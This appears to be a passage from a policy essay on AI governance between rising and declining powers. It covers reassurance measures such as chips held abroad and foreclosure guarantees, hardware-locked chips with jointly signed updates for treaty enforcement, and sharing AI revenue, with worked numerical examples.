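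The table leaves out a drawback of free exit. If a member has a 40% chance of declining and leaving, its partners cannot rely on it, and they may keep secret laboratories ready in case it goes. A sensible compromise would punish cheating far more severely than open withdrawal and use a notice period to remove the departing state's head start. Members could lengthen the notice period if they became confident they could detect a sprint by an outsider.

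### Promises by the rising state

A declining state has more reason to stay in a shared arrangement, and less reason to attack, if it believes its rival will not abuse its growing power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper gives two reasons why this is difficult. The United States may not keep its promise once it no longer needs other countries' cooperation, which the paper calls the power-shift problem. Its leaders or their aims may also change, which the paper calls the type-shift problem. For example, the United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump.

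Gestures that require a sacrifice do not help much. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominance, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government would sacrifice 5 to make a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would do the same, because it could then wait and collect its 100, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture.

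A penalty that applies only if the promise is broken works better, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Damage to America's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country needs less foreign goodwill.

Patell and Guest consider what they call reducible costs among the more promising signals. The United States would hand over something valuable at the start and get it back, or keep using it, only if it kept its commitments. For example, it could house many American AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments.

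A fixed deposit would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. If America's economy grew by 18% a year, money worth 10% of its output today would be worth only 2% of its output after ten years. Chips held abroad would keep pace only if the United States kept adding to them. If its total computing power doubled every nine months and it stopped sending chips abroad, a 30% share held there would fall to 15% in nine months. A declining state should watch for a drop in that share, since it would be an early sign that the leader was preparing to break its promise. An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and its main target at almost the same moment.

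The most reassuring option would be to make abuse impossible, for example with weapons that cannot fire unless an enemy attacks first. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Rivals who were confident that it worked would have nothing to fear from those weapons, but they would have to be sure that nobody could trick the weapons into firing and that America had no unrestricted ones. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters a given country's airspace, would be easier to check. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but current training methods are not reliable enough for a guarantee.

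Penalties could also take effect automatically. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, and even an automatic penalty needs governments to carry it out.

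Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. A rival that would lose ten times as much from American domination as from a preventive war has reason to attack only if it thinks domination is more than 10% likely. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, a 60% chance that America would be the one to get it and a 50% chance that America would abuse it. The combined risk is 15%. Lowering the estimated chance of abuse to 30% would reduce the combined risk to 9%, which is below the threshold. If the rival were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage from AI, the estimated chance of abuse would have to fall below 10%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much easier to demonstrate while rivals are still unsure, and they recommend combining several modest measures. These include appointing officials known for restraint and requiring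 the president to consult Congress before a first strike.

These measures address a rival's fear for its survival, but not its loss of markets and influence. The paper also covers only American promises. If China were the rising state, its government would have no opposition party or independent legislature to hold it to its promises, so it would probably have to rely more on deposits and technical limits.

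### Chips that enforce the rules

A member would gain less by leaving the treaty if its chips were built to keep the rules in force after it left. The chips Aarne and Petrie describe could either report how they have been used, leaving governments to punish violations, or block forbidden work.

Chips that block forbidden computations would get their rules from software updates. Every state in a small group of major states would have to digitally sign each update, which would expire after, say, three months. A chip without a valid update would lock. A government that left the treaty could not rewrite the rules alone, so it would have to make or buy unrestricted chips before it could run the forbidden computations, and the others would have time to react.

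A state's signature would count as much after its decline as before. Aarne and Petrie suggest that lagging states could also hold licences that much of the leader's AI hardware would need to keep working. They do not expect anyone to use this power often. It would mainly help a lagging state negotiate for slower development or a share of the technology.

Locks on chips might not be an effective safeguard for long. If the leader controlled its own chip production and computing power kept doubling every nine months, new unrestricted chips could match the computing power of the locked ones within that time. Members could make this harder by spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could produce advanced chips alone. The supply chain is already partly divided in this way among Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and American companies.

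A veto over updates would also invite blackmail, since a member could refuse to sign and let everyone's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signatories extend the old rules during a dispute. With three signatories, though, two could together pressure the third. Another safeguard is a basic set of permitted uses that nobody could switch off, but Aarne and Petrie think early versions of the technology could not support it.

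Locked chips could be less stable than chips that only report. A bloc that secretly found a way to unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked might raise its chance of winning a race above 74%, the point at which defecting becomes worthwhile in Aarne and Petrie's main example. With chips that only report, the rival could respond as soon as it discovered the violation. But these chips also leave everyone with unrestricted computing power ready to use, so if the treaty collapsed, a race could begin almost overnight.

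Trustworthy chips of this kind do not exist yet, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that developing them could take several years. Scher and colleagues think that until then, verification would need inspectors at the data centres, unless the members switched the chips off.

### Sharing the gains

Sharing income from AI would give a declining state a reason to stay that grew with the leader's success, provided the payment was a percentage of the leader's output. In the American-lead scenario, a payment of 2% of American output initially equals about 3% of China's output. After ten years, it is worth almost 12% of China's output if the percentage is fixed, but about 2% if the sum is fixed. A member that would forfeit a percentage by leaving would therefore have more to lose each year, without facing threats that might deter it from joining.

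Payments on this scale would soften the decline but not stop it. Keeping China's share of world income at its original level would take about 12% of American output after ten years. Doing the same for every other country would take about 56%. America would still be more than twice as rich as when it started, but no American government is likely to agree to payments that large.

A percentage also depends on honest accounting and does not solve the commitment problem, since the leader could still stop paying. Access to models may be easier to guarantee than money. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it with agreed countries, possibly at a market price. They admit this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model. The recipients would also need enough chips of their own to benefit from the model.

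The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries to share revenue from oil or minerals they extract from the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from their coasts. They must pay 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, rising to 7% from the twelfth. The United States, which had the most advanced seabed mining technology, refused to sign the convention in 1982, partly because it would have made mining companies share their technology. A 1994 agreement removed that requirement, but the United States still has not joined.
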